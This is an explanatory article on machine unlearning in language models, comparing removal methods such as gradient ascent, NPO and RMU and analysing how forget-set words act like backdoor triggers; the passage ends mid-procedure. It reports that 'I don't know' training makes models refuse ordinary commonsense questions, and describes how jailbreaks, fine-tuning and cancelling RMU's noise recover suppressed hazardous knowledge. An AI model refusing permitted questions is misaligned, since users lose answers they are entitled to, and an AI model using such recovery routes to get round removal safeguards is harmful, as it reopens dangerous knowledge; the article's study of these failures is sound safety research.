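# Unintended behaviour in AI models after knowledge is removed, and its likeness to backdoors

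## Removing knowledge from a model, and what a backdoor is

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it no longer shows some chosen knowledge or behaviour, without training it again from the start. A language model spreads what it learns from text over billions of numerical parameters, so it has no separate entry for a given fact that a developer could delete. Unlearning is therefore further training aimed at one subject, and it can also change how the model behaves on other subjects. The model before unlearning is called the base model, and any change outside the target subject is called a side effect.

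Some of these side effects resemble backdoors, the term security researchers use for behaviour that stays dormant until something in the input triggers it. For example, a model that has unlearned hazardous biology may answer general questions about as well as the base model did, but fail when a question mentions a virus, even if the question has nothing to do with biology. The resemblance matters to anyone judging whether such a model is fit for use, because ordinary accuracy tests are poor at finding backdoors.

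### Why developers remove knowledge

The first problem in machine unlearning came from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, the California Consumer Privacy Act and Canada's PIPEDA let people ask a company to delete their personal data. In their survey *Machine Unlearning*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2024) interpret this duty as covering both the database record and the data's influence on any model trained with it, an influence that remains after the record is deleted.

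The sure remedy is to take the records out of the training data and train a new model on what remains. The new model has never seen them, so it serves as the reference for judging every other method. It is also very expensive, and a company would have to pay the price again at each round of requests. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning*, a second survey, sort the cheaper alternatives into two groups. Exact unlearning still retrains on the remaining data but speeds the retraining up. Approximate unlearning skips retraining and alters the parameters of the existing model directly. If *D* is the training data, *D*ᵤ the part to remove, *A* the training procedure and *Ā* the unlearning procedure, both groups aim at

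*Ā*(*D*ᵤ, *A*(*D*)) ≈ *A*(*D* without *D*ᵤ),

that is, at a model that nobody could tell apart from the retrained one.

A developer who uses approximate unlearning has to demonstrate that the resulting model is like one retrained without the removed data. Wang and colleagues give reasons why this likeness is hard to achieve. Training involves chance, so the same data can yield different models. Each training step also builds on the steps before it, so one record affects everything the model learns afterwards. An unlearned model is also typically less useful than a retrained one, sometimes drastically so when the developer removes a lot of data.

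Copyright is another motive. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) lists copyrighted material, private data and harmful content as concerns about training on text from the web. With a copyright claim, as with a privacy request, someone can usually identify the text in question.

For hazardous subjects, *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposes removing knowledge because other safeguards are weak. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users can get round refusals with specially written prompts ("jailbreaks"). Developers can also filter dangerous text out of the training data, but a user who can fine-tune the model (train it further on a small dataset) can put the knowledge back. If a model lacks the knowledge, a jailbreak cannot extract it. A company that serves its model over the internet can remove the knowledge after any such fine-tuning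 and before the model answers anyone.

"Knowledge useful for making a bioweapon" is hard to unlearn because it is not a list of records. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning because it concerns specific, identifiable data. Much hazardous knowledge has good uses too, and a model may rebuild a removed ability from harmless facts that it still has. They also warn that selective removal can itself produce unintended behaviour, because knowledge inside a model is entangled and the effects of removing some of it are hard to predict. Testing is also weaker without a definite *D*ᵤ, because nobody can train the reference model and developers fall back on benchmark scores.

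### Forget set, retain set and the two-part objective

Approximate unlearning of a subject needs a forget set of text that represents the knowledge to be removed and a retain set that represents the knowledge to be kept. Li and colleagues used the research papers behind their test questions as the forget set for biology, and relevant passages from GitHub, where programmers share code, as the forget set for cybersecurity. Their retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

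Training then lowers a single number, the loss, which has two parts:

*L* = *α*_f · *L*_forget + *α*_r · *L*_retain.

The forget loss is small when the model no longer handles forget-set text as the base model did. Methods differ mainly in how they define this loss. The retain loss is small when the model still handles retain-set text as before. Developers often compute it from representations, the vectors of internal activations for each token (a word or piece of a word) at a given layer. They keep a frozen copy of the base model, run the same retain-set text through both models, and take the squared distance between the two sets of representations. At each step, the training program draws a batch from the forget set and another from the retain set, computes both losses, and adjusts the parameters to lower their weighted sum. The weights *α*_f and *α*_r set the trade-off between forgetting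 and preserving how the model handles retain-set text.

This formula has no term for text that belongs to neither set. The model's behaviour on such text depends on how it generalises from the text it was trained on, and an encyclopaedia sample contains little introductory virology. Li and colleagues had prepared retain sets closer to the two subjects but left them unused, because their method worked better when the retain set was clearly unlike the forget set. Similar material risked teaching the model the removed knowledge again. This choice greatly lowered scores on virology and computer security, the school subjects nearest to the targets, though general biology was preserved. Using the WMDP documents as the forget set and Wikitext as the retain set has nonetheless become standard, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still does so.

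### WMDP and MMLU

Most of the numbers in this literature come from two multiple-choice tests. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) consists of several thousand expert-written questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The writers used precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge as a proxy for it, to avoid publishing dangerous material. To check whether the proxy was accurate, Li and colleagues held back 122 biology questions that they judged too sensitive to release. Models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. Researchers use MMLU, which covers general knowledge across many academic and professional subjects, to measure what a model has kept after unlearning.

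Each question has four options. The tester compares the scores the model assigns to A, B, C and D as its next token and takes the highest as its answer. A model that knows nothing about the subject has a one in four chance of being right, so a score of 25% indicates guessing. On a test of this size, guessing nearly always scores within about two percentage points of that. A score of 0% would be strange, because a model has to know the right answers to avoid them so consistently.

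In one successful unlearning run, Dang and colleagues applied a variant of Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) to Zephyr-7B, an openly available chat model with seven billion parameters. RMU disturbs a model's representations of forget-set text.

| Zephyr-7B | WMDP (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 54.4 | 58.4 |
| After unlearning | 25.6 | 55.9 |
| Guessing | 25 | 25 |

These figures are easier to read as points above guessing. On WMDP the margin shrinks from 29.4 points to 0.6, so almost nothing measurable is left. On MMLU it falls from 33.4 to 30.9. Neither score means much without the other. When Li and colleagues ran an older method called LLMU on the same model, the biology score fell by only six points, while the MMLU score fell by thirteen and the conversation score dropped from 7.33 to 1.00.

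A WMDP score near 25 is stronger evidence about the answers a model gives than about what its parameters still hold. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of their unlearned models and found that these did little better than chance, which they took as a sign that the knowledge was not merely masked. But in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) cite several later studies in which removed knowledge came back, in some cases after only fine-tuning on an unrelated task. They conclude that current methods hide knowledge rather than erase it. The later results carry more weight, because failing to recover knowledge with one tool does not rule out recovering it with another.

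### What a backdoor is

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the idea of a backdoor to the study of neural networks. It describes a customer who pays an outside firm to train a network, tests it on images the firm has never seen, and accepts it if it is accurate enough. A dishonest firm can deliver a network that passes this test but misbehaves on inputs the firm has chosen.

A backdoor has a trigger, which is a feature of the input, and a triggered behaviour, which appears when that feature is present. The network behaves normally on all other inputs. Gu and colleagues built backdoors by adding to the training set copies of its images with the trigger pasted in and a false label attached, then training as usual. In their best-known case, the trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note on a stop sign. The network classified 90.3% of the marked stop signs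 as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unmarked signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the altered images.

Those two figures correspond to the two standard measures of a backdoor. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the triggered behaviour, and clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without the trigger. A network that gets everything wrong would have a high attack success rate by some definitions, but any customer who tested it would notice. High clean accuracy makes a backdoor hard to find. The customer's test images contain no yellow squares, so testing on them will not reveal the backdoor.

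The triggered behaviour need not be a particular wrong answer. Gu and colleagues also trained a network to give any wrong label when the square was present, which they count as an attack on accuracy alone. This version is the closer relative of what happens after unlearning, and its results hold a lesson for testers:

| Average accuracy on traffic signs (%) | No square | Yellow square |
|---|---|---|
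| Honestly trained network | 90.0 | 82.0 |
| Network with backdoor | 86.4 | 1.3 |

The honestly trained network also scored eight points lower on marked signs than on unmarked ones. A sticker makes a sign harder to read, and an out-of-place technical term may likewise make a question harder. A fair test therefore compares the unlearned model with the base model on the same altered questions, because the fall in the unlearned model's score alone would overstate the damage from unlearning.

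### Three kinds of side effect

Unlearning can go wrong in ways that call for different tests.

- **Failure that depends on a trigger.** Dang and colleagues, in their 2025 paper, replaced a wrong option in MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the WMDP forget set, and an RMU model's accuracy fell well below the base model's.
- **Lost harmless knowledge.** Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, found that an RMU model could not say coherently how virology relates to other sciences, although its MMLU score had slipped only from 58.5% to 57.4%.
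- **Changed general behaviour.** In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang and colleagues pushed the representations of forget-set text in a direction associated with truthfulness, and Zephyr-7B's score on one version of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, rose from 39.0% to 44.9%.

The researchers intended the change in truthfulness, which was an improvement. It belongs on the list because they trained the model only on biology and cybersecurity text and Wikipedia articles, yet its answers changed on questions unrelated to biology or cybersecurity. A developer who chose the direction carelessly could cause a similar change by accident.

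One bad answer is not always enough to tell whether a word triggered the failure or the model lost the knowledge. The question about virology contains a word that is probably common in the forget set, so the word may have disrupted an answer that the model could otherwise give. Asking for the same fact in other words helps to tell which happened. If the model then answers correctly, the original wording caused the failure, but if it fails under every phrasing, it has more likely lost the knowledge.

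The first kind of failure is called "backdoor-style" because the model answers most inputs normally but answers badly when a certain word is present. The term doesn't imply an attacker. Even a deliberately planted backdoor can be innocent. Wang and colleagues describe schemes that plant one in the data due for deletion, then test whether the trigger still works after unlearning. Nobody planted a backdoor in the "SARS-CoV-2" case. Dang and colleagues, who took the comparison furthest in 2025, state that the model acquires no new malicious capability, only an accidental link between forget-set words and disrupted representations.

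## Choosing a removal method: what each one teaches the model to do instead

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token whatever the question is, so it still outputs something when asked about a subject it has unlearned. Every unlearning method therefore trains some replacement behaviour on that subject, such as gibberish, a wrong answer or a refusal, and the replacement strongly influences the side effects.

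*A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) divides methods by whether the developer picks the replacement answer. Targeted methods train the model towards a chosen reply, such as "I don't know". Untargeted methods only train it away from the old answer, so nobody can predict what will replace it. The new answer may be a hallucination, a fluent but false statement.

### Gradient ascent

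Ordinary training lowers the prediction loss, −log *π*(*y*|*x*), where *π*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model gives to the answer *y* after the question *x*. Gradient ascent raises this loss on the forget set. The original training pushed the loss down on those examples, so pushing it back up should roughly undo that training. Written as a quantity to minimise, the loss is

*L*_GA = E[log *π*(*y*|*x*)],

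where E means the average over the forget set.

The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so this loss has no minimum and training never converges. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) showed that the gradient for a simple classifier stays roughly the same size even after the classifier has stopped predicting the old label, so each step moves the parameters about as far as the one before. A language model uses the same parameters for every other subject, so its general ability drops quickly and it ends up repeating words or producing gibberish. Zhang and colleagues call this catastrophic collapse.

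Zhang and colleagues measured the collapse on TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers train a model on all 200 and then try to make it unlearn 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Because the authors are invented, the model has no other source of information about them, so researchers can build a proper reference model by training on the remaining authors only. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with this reference. Zhang and colleagues count forgetting as meaningful when the p-value is above 0.05, where the test shows no clear difference between the two models.

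When removing 1% of the authors, gradient ascent reached its best forget quality at the sixth training step and then deteriorated sharply, even with a retain loss. Its forget quality never reached 0.05 when removing 5% or 10%. A developer can stop training early, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in when to stop.

Lowering the learning rate doesn't make gradient ascent without a retain loss selective. At the lowest rate tried in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025), the method reduced the accuracy of Yi-6B, a model with six billion parameters, by 13.5 points on the forget set and 11.5 points on the retain set.

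### Negative Preference Optimization

Zhang and colleagues designed Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) to slow the collapse. They adapted it from direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way of training chat models on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO treats each forget-set answer as rejected and supplies no preferred answer. Let *r* be the probability that the model now gives to the answer, divided by the probability that the base model gave it. The loss is

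*L*_NPO = (2/*β*) · E[log(1 + *r*ᵝ)],

where *β* is a positive number that the developer sets. The ratio *r* starts at 1 and falls as unlearning proceeds. However far it falls, the loss stays above zero.

For each answer, the NPO gradient equals the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight:

*w* = 2*r*ᵝ / (1 + *r*ᵝ).

With *β* = 0.1 and an answer 50 tokens long, *r* = 1 at the start, so *w* = 1 and the two methods take the same step. Suppose training then cuts each token's probability to 1/e (about 37%) of its old value. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the token probabilities, so *r* = e⁻⁵⁰ and *r*ᵝ = e⁻⁵, or about 0.0067, which makes *w* about 0.013. Gradient ascent would still push on this answer at full strength, while NPO has almost stopped.

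| Answer's probability relative to the base model (*r*) | Weight in gradient ascent | Weight in NPO, *β* = 0.1 | Weight in NPO, *β* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| e⁻¹⁰ | 1 | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| e⁻²⁰ | 1 | 0.24 | 0.90 |
| e⁻⁵⁰ | 1 | 0.013 | 0.76 |

The last column shows how much depends on *β*. As *β* approaches zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent. NPO also never completely stops changing the parameters. For a simple logistic model, Zhang and colleagues proved that the parameters drift from their starting point linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, and roughly logarithmically under NPO.

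On TOFU, a model fine-tuned with NPO and a retain loss answered questions about the forgotten authors in fluent sentences of the usual form, but with the wrong details. The retain loss helped with forgetting as well as general ability. Forget quality rose as Zhang and colleagues increased the retain weight from 0 to 2, then fell when they raised it to 5. They suspect that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts.

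Studies disagree on how well NPO handles larger removals. Zhang and colleagues found that NPO with a retain loss was the only method to keep forget quality above 0.05 when they removed 10% of the authors. *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested NPO on a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, and reported forget quality of 0.81 at 1%, 0.24 at 5% and 0.00 at 10%. Each team was proposing its own method, and Zhang and colleagues reported every method at its best point in training, which a developer without a reference model could not identify. The less favourable figures are the safer guide for anyone with a lot to remove.

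Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, object to any method that trains directly against the correct answers. They report that such training distorts the probabilities of the answers' words even in unrelated contexts. It can also reveal the answer in a multiple-choice test, because the model avoids the correct option to an unnatural degree. Their alternative keeps the true answer out of the loss entirely. The model generates several answers to each forget-set question and is then trained on a preferred one, such as one unlike the base model's answer.

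### Training towards "I don't know"

A developer can instead supply the reply. The simplest version fine-tunes the model on forget-set questions paired with "I don't know", using the ordinary prediction loss. A second version uses DPO, with "I don't know" as the preferred answer and the old answer as the rejected one:

*L*_DPO = −(1/*β*) · E[log σ(*β* log *r*_idk − *β* log *r*_old)].

Here *r*_idk and *r*_old are the probabilities of the two answers relative to the base model, and σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as "I don't know" becomes more likely relative to the old answer.

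Models trained in either way tend to refuse too often. Zhang and colleagues found that these models also replied "I don't know" to commonsense questions. The forget set contains many examples of when to give this reply and none of when to withhold it, so the retain set has to show which questions the model should still answer. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* argues that the usual retain losses are insufficient for targeted methods, and adds another loss to preserve ordinary answers. Over-refusal is at least easy to notice, because a user who gets "I don't know" can see that the model hasn't answered.

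A developer who only wants the model to refuse may not need to retrain it. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) describes systems that leave the parameters fixed and use a prompt or a separate detector to catch questions about the unwanted subject. The unchanged model answers all other questions. This avoids side effects inside the model, but the knowledge remains there, and questions flagged by mistake go unanswered.

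### Representation Misdirection for Unlearning

RMU works on representations instead of answers. The developer draws a random vector **u** of length 1, multiplies it by a number *c*, and uses the result as the target vector for all forget-set text. In the notation of Dang and colleagues (2025), the loss is

*L*_RMU = *α*_f · E‖**z**_f − *c***u**‖² + *α*_r · E‖**z**_r − **z**_r,base‖².

The vectors **z**_f and **z**_r are the model's representations of forget-set and retain-set text at one chosen layer, and **z**_r,base is the base model's version of **z**_r. The forget term is small when text about the removed subject produces the target vector regardless of its content, and the second term is the retain loss. Both terms are squared distances and can't fall below zero, so RMU avoids the unbounded loss that makes models collapse under gradient ascent.

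The target vector has to stay the same throughout training. Two random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular. Dang and colleagues point out in *Beyond forgetting* that using a new vector at each step would therefore push the representations in unrelated directions and leave them aligned with the base model's. For the same reason, a random target is unlikely to match a direction that carries meaning, although a developer can choose one deliberately. Li and colleagues, who invented RMU, attribute its effect more to the increased size of the representations than to any particular direction.

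Models treated with RMU typically respond to questions about the removed subject with gibberish. Arditi (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, asked an RMU version of Zephyr-7B about virology and software exploits. One answer was the word "The" followed by blank lines, and another was a string of unconnected words. At the layer where RMU had applied its loss, activations on these questions suddenly became much larger and differed sharply from the base model's. Arditi concluded that the model injects a lot of noise when a prompt concerns the removed subject and otherwise behaves much as before.

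RMU may have more in common with NPO than the formulas suggest. Dang and colleagues (2025) consider the effect of adding small random noise, with mean zero and variance *μ*, to the representation of a forget-set example. The expected loss on the old answer rises by about (*μ*/2) · Tr(*H*), where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of that loss and Tr(*H*) is the sum of its diagonal entries. Tr(*H*) is positive wherever the loss curves upwards, so the noise makes the old answer less likely, which is what NPO directly aims to do. The argument assumes small noise, whereas RMU adds a large fixed vector, so it supports a similarity between the methods but does not prove that they are equivalent.

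RMU also uses a single target for all forget-set text, which makes it easy for the model to learn the accidental link behind the "SARS-CoV-2" case. A developer who picks RMU should therefore expect trouble with harmless questions that contain forget words.

### Task vectors

Task vectors remove a subject by arithmetic on the parameters. Ilharco and colleagues published the idea in 2023, and Barez and colleagues count their work among current unlearning methods. The developer makes a copy of the base model and trains it on the forget set in the ordinary way, so that it gets better at the subject. With *θ*_base and *θ*_copy as the parameters of the two models, the task vector and the unlearned model are

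*τ* = *θ*_copy − *θ*_base,

*θ*_new = *θ*_base − *λτ*,

where *λ* is a positive number. If adding *τ* strengthens the subject, subtracting it should weaken it.

The copy goes through normal training with a loss that has a lower limit, so it can't collapse as gradient ascent does. The developer can also try several values of *λ* afterwards without retraining. But *τ* contains everything the copy learned from the forget set, including the style and vocabulary of the text. If the forget set consists of research papers, the subtraction could weaken the model's handling of scientific prose in general. The method also doesn't specify what the model should do instead, so the new behaviour is whatever the altered parameters produce. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues included task vectors in their comparisons on TOFU, so these expectations come from the formula and need checking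 on the model in question.

### Rewritten text: the Harry Potter experiment

Eldan and Russinovich took another route in 2023, when they tried to make a model forget the Harry Potter novels. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, they used language models and carefully designed prompts to generate replacement text, then fine-tuned the model on it. The loss is the ordinary prediction loss with a substitute answer *ỹ* in place of the true one:

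*L*_rewrite = E[−log *π*(*ỹ*|*x*)].

This method uses the same formula as fine-tuning on "I don't know", but the replacement text is a sensible continuation that leaves out the true information. For example, a sentence about Hogwarts might become one about an ordinary boarding school. The model learns to continue the text fluently, as if it had never been trained on the Harry Potter books.

Training should be about as stable as any other fine-tuning, because the model learns to produce replacement text, not just to avoid the original. Most of the work is in rewriting the training text. The replacement text is fluent but false, which matters much more for science than for a novel. A developer who rewrote virology papers this way would be training the model on false virology, and the errors might spread to related facts the model needs. The original knowledge may also survive, since later tests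 still extracted information about the novels from the treated model.

### Suppression or erasure

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should stop calling most of these methods unlearning. They would keep the word for removing the influence of a specific set of training data, and would judge success by comparison with a retrained model. They class gradient ascent and NPO as suppression of likely outputs, RMU as obfuscation, training the model to say "I don't know" as refusal, and the Harry Potter method as knowledge editing. They think WMDP measures how far a developer has suppressed a capability.

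Their argument has practical consequences. Suppose a company trains a model on someone else's worked mathematics solutions and later has to remove them. A model that refuses those exact problems will pass a simple test, but it may keep the reasoning skill it gained from the solutions. A very low score can also be misleading. A model retrained without the solutions would still get some forget-set questions partly right, so a model that refuses them all is further from that reference, even though most tests would rank it higher.

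A developer worried about bioweapons may not need the model to resemble a retrained one, as long as it gives no dangerous help. Whether suppression is enough depends on who might try to undo it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes three levels of unlearning. Behavioural suppression holds against people who can only send the model ordinary prompts. Attenuation weakens the internal representation of the knowledge without removing it. True forgetting would hold even against someone with full access to the parameters. The survey classes most gradient-based methods as behavioural suppression and calls true forgetting an open challenge.

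Arditi's analysis suggests that RMU does some of each. Cancelling the injected noise made the model coherent again and restored about 71% of the score it had lost on WMDP biology and about 45% of the score it had lost on cybersecurity, so RMU had hidden that share of the knowledge. The rest did not come back, perhaps because RMU had turned neurons that once handled the subject into sources of noise, but Arditi's preliminary checks of this were inconclusive. The investigation took a few days and covered one model. In a comment on the note, one of RMU's developers said their paper had mostly considered outsiders who reach the model through a company's interface. Those outsiders could not cancel the noise this way.

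Xu and colleagues tested whether six removal methods, including versions of gradient ascent and NPO, erase knowledge or only suppress it. After a single removal request, forgetting was mostly reversible. With two of the methods, accuracy on the forget set returned to about 77% in a recovery test, against 78.9% before unlearning. Repeated requests sometimes made performance collapse on both the forget set and the retain set, but in some of those cases it recovered fully, so even a large loss of ability is poor evidence of erasure. They found one case of forgetting that seemed both permanent and confined to its target, an outcome they describe as exceptionally hard to achieve.

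Theory also gives a reason to distrust output scores. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) separates a model into a backbone, which computes the hidden representations, and a decoder, which turns them into words. Changing the decoder can make the removed information almost invisible in the output, but the amount left in the representations depends only on the backbone. Kim and colleagues illustrated this division with two TOFU models, one trained on every author and one that had never seen the forget set. On its own, the second model predicted 61% of the answer tokens about the forget-set authors. When the researchers transplanted a single internal vector from the first model at each prediction, the second model got every token right, so the answer was already complete before the last layers. Neither model had gone through unlearning, so the experiment shows where the knowledge is but not how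 much of it a given method leaves behind.

Feng, Xu and colleagues show in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some recovery tests put substantial new information into the model, so a good score afterwards may reflect information the test added. This objection applies to Xu and colleagues' result for single requests, because their test reused the forget set. It is weaker against Arditi's result, which involved no further training. The exact share of knowledge that survives is therefore uncertain, but a developer should assume that suppressed knowledge can resurface.

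### Comparing the methods

| Method | What the model does instead | Stability | Side effects to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Repeats words or produces gibberish | Poor; collapses unless training stops in time | Broad loss of ability |
| NPO | Gives fluent wrong answers | Much better, if *β* is not too small | Convincing errors; distorted word probabilities elsewhere |
| Training towards "I don't know" | Declines to answer | Fairly good with a retain loss | Refusal of ordinary questions |
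| RMU | Produces gibberish | Good; the loss has a lower limit | Failure on harmless questions with forget words; damage to neighbouring subjects |
| Task vector | Unspecified | No runaway training; depends on *λ* | Loss of style or skills shared with the forget set (inferred from the formula) |
| Rewritten text | Gives generic or invented answers | Similar to ordinary fine-tuning | False statements that may spread to related facts (inferred from the method) |

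There is little reason to use gradient ascent on its own. When users act on a product's answers, a visible refusal is safer than a fluent mistake. This counts against NPO and rewritten text, even where they score well. RMU has the best-documented record on hazardous subjects, but neither WMDP nor MMLU is designed to detect its characteristic failure. A developer who plans to publish the model's parameters should not rely on any of the six methods to keep the knowledge inaccessible.

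## Testing whether words from the removed subject now act as triggers

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, replaced one wrong option in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2". This should make a question about art history, for example, easier, because a virus is obviously the wrong answer. Zephyr-7B generally did score higher on the altered questions than on the originals. After RMU had removed hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from the same model, its accuracy fell by about 28% overall and by nearly 30% in college biology, which left it close to guessing.

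This model lacks what Dang and colleagues (2025) call retain-robustness, an unlearned model's ability to keep its general knowledge when a harmless question happens to contain forget words. They consider ordinary users of a company's service, who can't see the model's parameters or training data and aren't trying to attack it. They explain the failure by arguing that unlearning has the same form as planting a backdoor.

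### Forgetting as backdoor training

Two functions describe how an attacker alters training examples to plant a backdoor. In *BadNets*, the trigger function *T* pasted a yellow square onto a stop sign, and the labelling function Ω changed the label to "speed limit".

Dang and colleagues write unlearning in the same notation. The forget set takes the place of the altered examples. *T* leaves its text unchanged, because the text already contains the forget words that will act as triggers. Ω discards the base model's representation of the text and puts the target vector *c***u** in its place. The loss is

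*L* = *α*_f · E[ℓ(*f*(*T*(**z**_f)), Ω(**z**_f,base))] + *α*_r · E[ℓ(*f*(**z**_r), **z**_r,base)],

where *f* is the model in training, **z**_f and **z**_r are representations of forget-set and retain-set text, and ℓ measures the distance between the model's output and the desired one. With *T*(**z**) = **z**, Ω(**z**) = *c***u** and squared distance for ℓ, this is the RMU loss again.

| Planting a backdoor | Unlearning with RMU |
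|---|---|
| Altered training examples | Forget set |
| Trigger, such as a yellow square | Forget word |
| False label | Target vector *c***u** |
| Unaltered training examples | Retain set |

The comparison helps explain why a single word can matter. RMU pushes the representation of every token in a forget-set document towards *c***u**, including common words such as "the". The retain loss pulls "the" back, because Wikipedia articles contain it too. But the retain set, Wikitext, dates from 2016, before SARS-CoV-2 had a name, so nothing in it pulls that term back. The model can lower both parts of the loss crudely, by producing the target vector once this term has appeared. A token's representation also depends on the tokens before it, so the disturbance can carry over from a wrong option to the end of the question, where the model picks its answer.

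Dang and colleagues describe the retain loss as a defence against the backdoor, which seems generous. The attacker in *BadNets* also trained on many unaltered images, which kept the network accurate on ordinary signs and so helped to hide the backdoor. A retain set without forget words has much the same effect. A real defence would have to include harmless text containing forget words, or make the model less sensitive to them in some other way. Dang and colleagues try the latter with Random Noise Augmentation, which adds noise to the retain-set representations.

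### Theorem 1: from a forget word to a wrong answer

Let **z** be the unlearned model's representation of a harmless question, and **z**′ its representation of the same question with a forget word in it. The forget word changes the representation by **ε** = **z**′ − **z**. Dang and colleagues assume that **ε** is small and normally distributed, with mean zero and variance *η* in every direction.

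When **ε** is small, the output changes roughly in proportion to it:

*f*(**z** + **ε**) ≈ *f*(**z**) + **J**ᵀ**ε**.

Here **J** is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the representation. A weighted sum of independent, normally distributed numbers is also normally distributed, which gives Theorem 1:

Δ = *f*(**z**′) − *f*(**z**) ~ N(0, *η* · **J**ᵀ**J**).

The size of the shift therefore depends on the word, through *η*, and on the question, through **J**. A strong trigger has a large *η*. A question has a large **J** if small changes in its representation change the output a lot.

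A shifted output is not yet a wrong answer, because the shift must be large enough to put another option in first place. Suppose the right option leads its nearest rival by a margin *m*, and **g** is the gradient of this margin with respect to the representation. Under Theorem 1, the change in the margin has variance *η*‖**g**‖², so the rival overtakes with probability

P = Φ(−*m* / (√*η* · ‖**g**‖)),

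where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The figures below use invented values, *m* = 1 and ‖**g**‖ = 5.

| *η* | Standard deviation of the change in margin | Probability that the rival overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 2.3% |
| 0.04 | 1.0 | 15.9% |
| 0.16 | 2.0 | 30.9% |

If the theorem holds, questions the model barely gets right should fail first, so a few easy questions containing a forget word would be a poor test.

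### Weak points in the argument

There is little evidence that **ε** is normally distributed. Dang and colleagues measured it at layer 7 on altered MMLU questions and plotted it along its first two principal components, the directions in which it varies most. The plots looked roughly normal and centred near zero. But a representation in Zephyr-7B has 4,096 dimensions, and two of them are weak evidence about the rest. The theorem also requires equal variance in every direction, which a plot of only two directions cannot establish. The plots may be centred near zero only because standard principal component analysis subtracts the average first.

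A mean of zero also fits badly with the backdoor account. If a forget word makes the model produce *c***u**, it should push the representation towards *c***u** every time, so the average shift should not be zero. Random noise moves accuracy towards chance, while a consistent push can take it below chance. Thaker and colleagues also tested a version of RMU with latent adversarial training, which is meant to make a model withstand interference with its internal activations. On the altered questions, it scored below chance in every category. A model might score below chance if it favours the inserted option or gives the same letter every time, so a tester should record which option the model picks as well as whether it is right.

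Theorem 1 applies equally to the base model, which has its own **ε** and *η* because any change of wording alters a representation. The theorem describes how a disturbance reaches the output, but it doesn't show that unlearning caused the disturbance. Comparing *η* before and after unlearning would test this directly, but the plots that Dang and colleagues describe cover only unlearned models.

The extension to NPO and DPO takes another step because these methods have no target vector. Dang and colleagues rely on the argument that RMU resembles NPO when the noise is small. RMU's fixed target fits that argument poorly, since its length was 6.5 in their experiments on Zephyr-7B and 20 on Llama-3-8B. They also acknowledge that noise would lower the loss near a local maximum.

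In the experiments, RMU and its variants generally raised the loss on WMDP questions, and both families of methods made the next layer less sensitive to added noise on forget-set text. These experiments suggest that the two families have similar effects on the removed subject, but they don't show that forget words disrupt harmless questions by the same mechanism in both. For NPO and DPO, the claim that forget words act as triggers therefore rests on the test results.

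### Where the likeness to a backdoor ends

Nobody plants the trigger in an unlearned model, and the model learns no new malicious skill. When the trigger works, the user gets a wrong answer or nonsense.

This failure is much easier to look for than a planted backdoor, because a developer who unlearns a subject has the forget set and can count its words to find likely triggers. The customer in *BadNets* didn't know the trigger and had no reason to test stop signs with yellow squares on them.

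Forget words can also be weaker triggers than those planted on purpose, and there are many of them. In the version of the *BadNets* attack that aimed only to cause wrong answers, the yellow square cut accuracy to 1.3%. The RMU model that Dang and colleagues trained from Zephyr-7B still answered 47.3% of questions correctly when "SARS-CoV-2" was among the options.

The remedies also differ. Someone who finds a planted backdoor wants the trigger to stop working altogether. After unlearning, the model should answer a harmless question that contains a word from the removed subject, but still fail at a request to make a virus more transmissible that contains the same word. A remedy that makes the model ignore such words could bring the hazardous knowledge back.

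### Running the test

The procedure below extends the published experiment with a neutral word as a second control.

1. **Choose the forget words.** List terms that are frequent in the forget set and rare or absent in the retain set, and take some from each removed subject. "SARS-CoV-2" covers biology but not cybersecurity.
2. **Choose the questions.** Use MMLU or a similar test, and leave out questions that contain "EXCEPT" or "NOT", where the inserted word could be a correct answer. Thaker and colleagues removed 265 questions for this reason, 21 of them in college biology.
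3. **Write three versions of each question.** Keep the original, make a copy in which a forget word replaces one wrong option, and make another in which a neutral term replaces the same option. The correct answer stays where it is.
4. **Run the base model and the unlearned model** on all three versions with identical prompts.
5. **Compare the changes,** by subject as well as overall.

An invented question shows the alteration:

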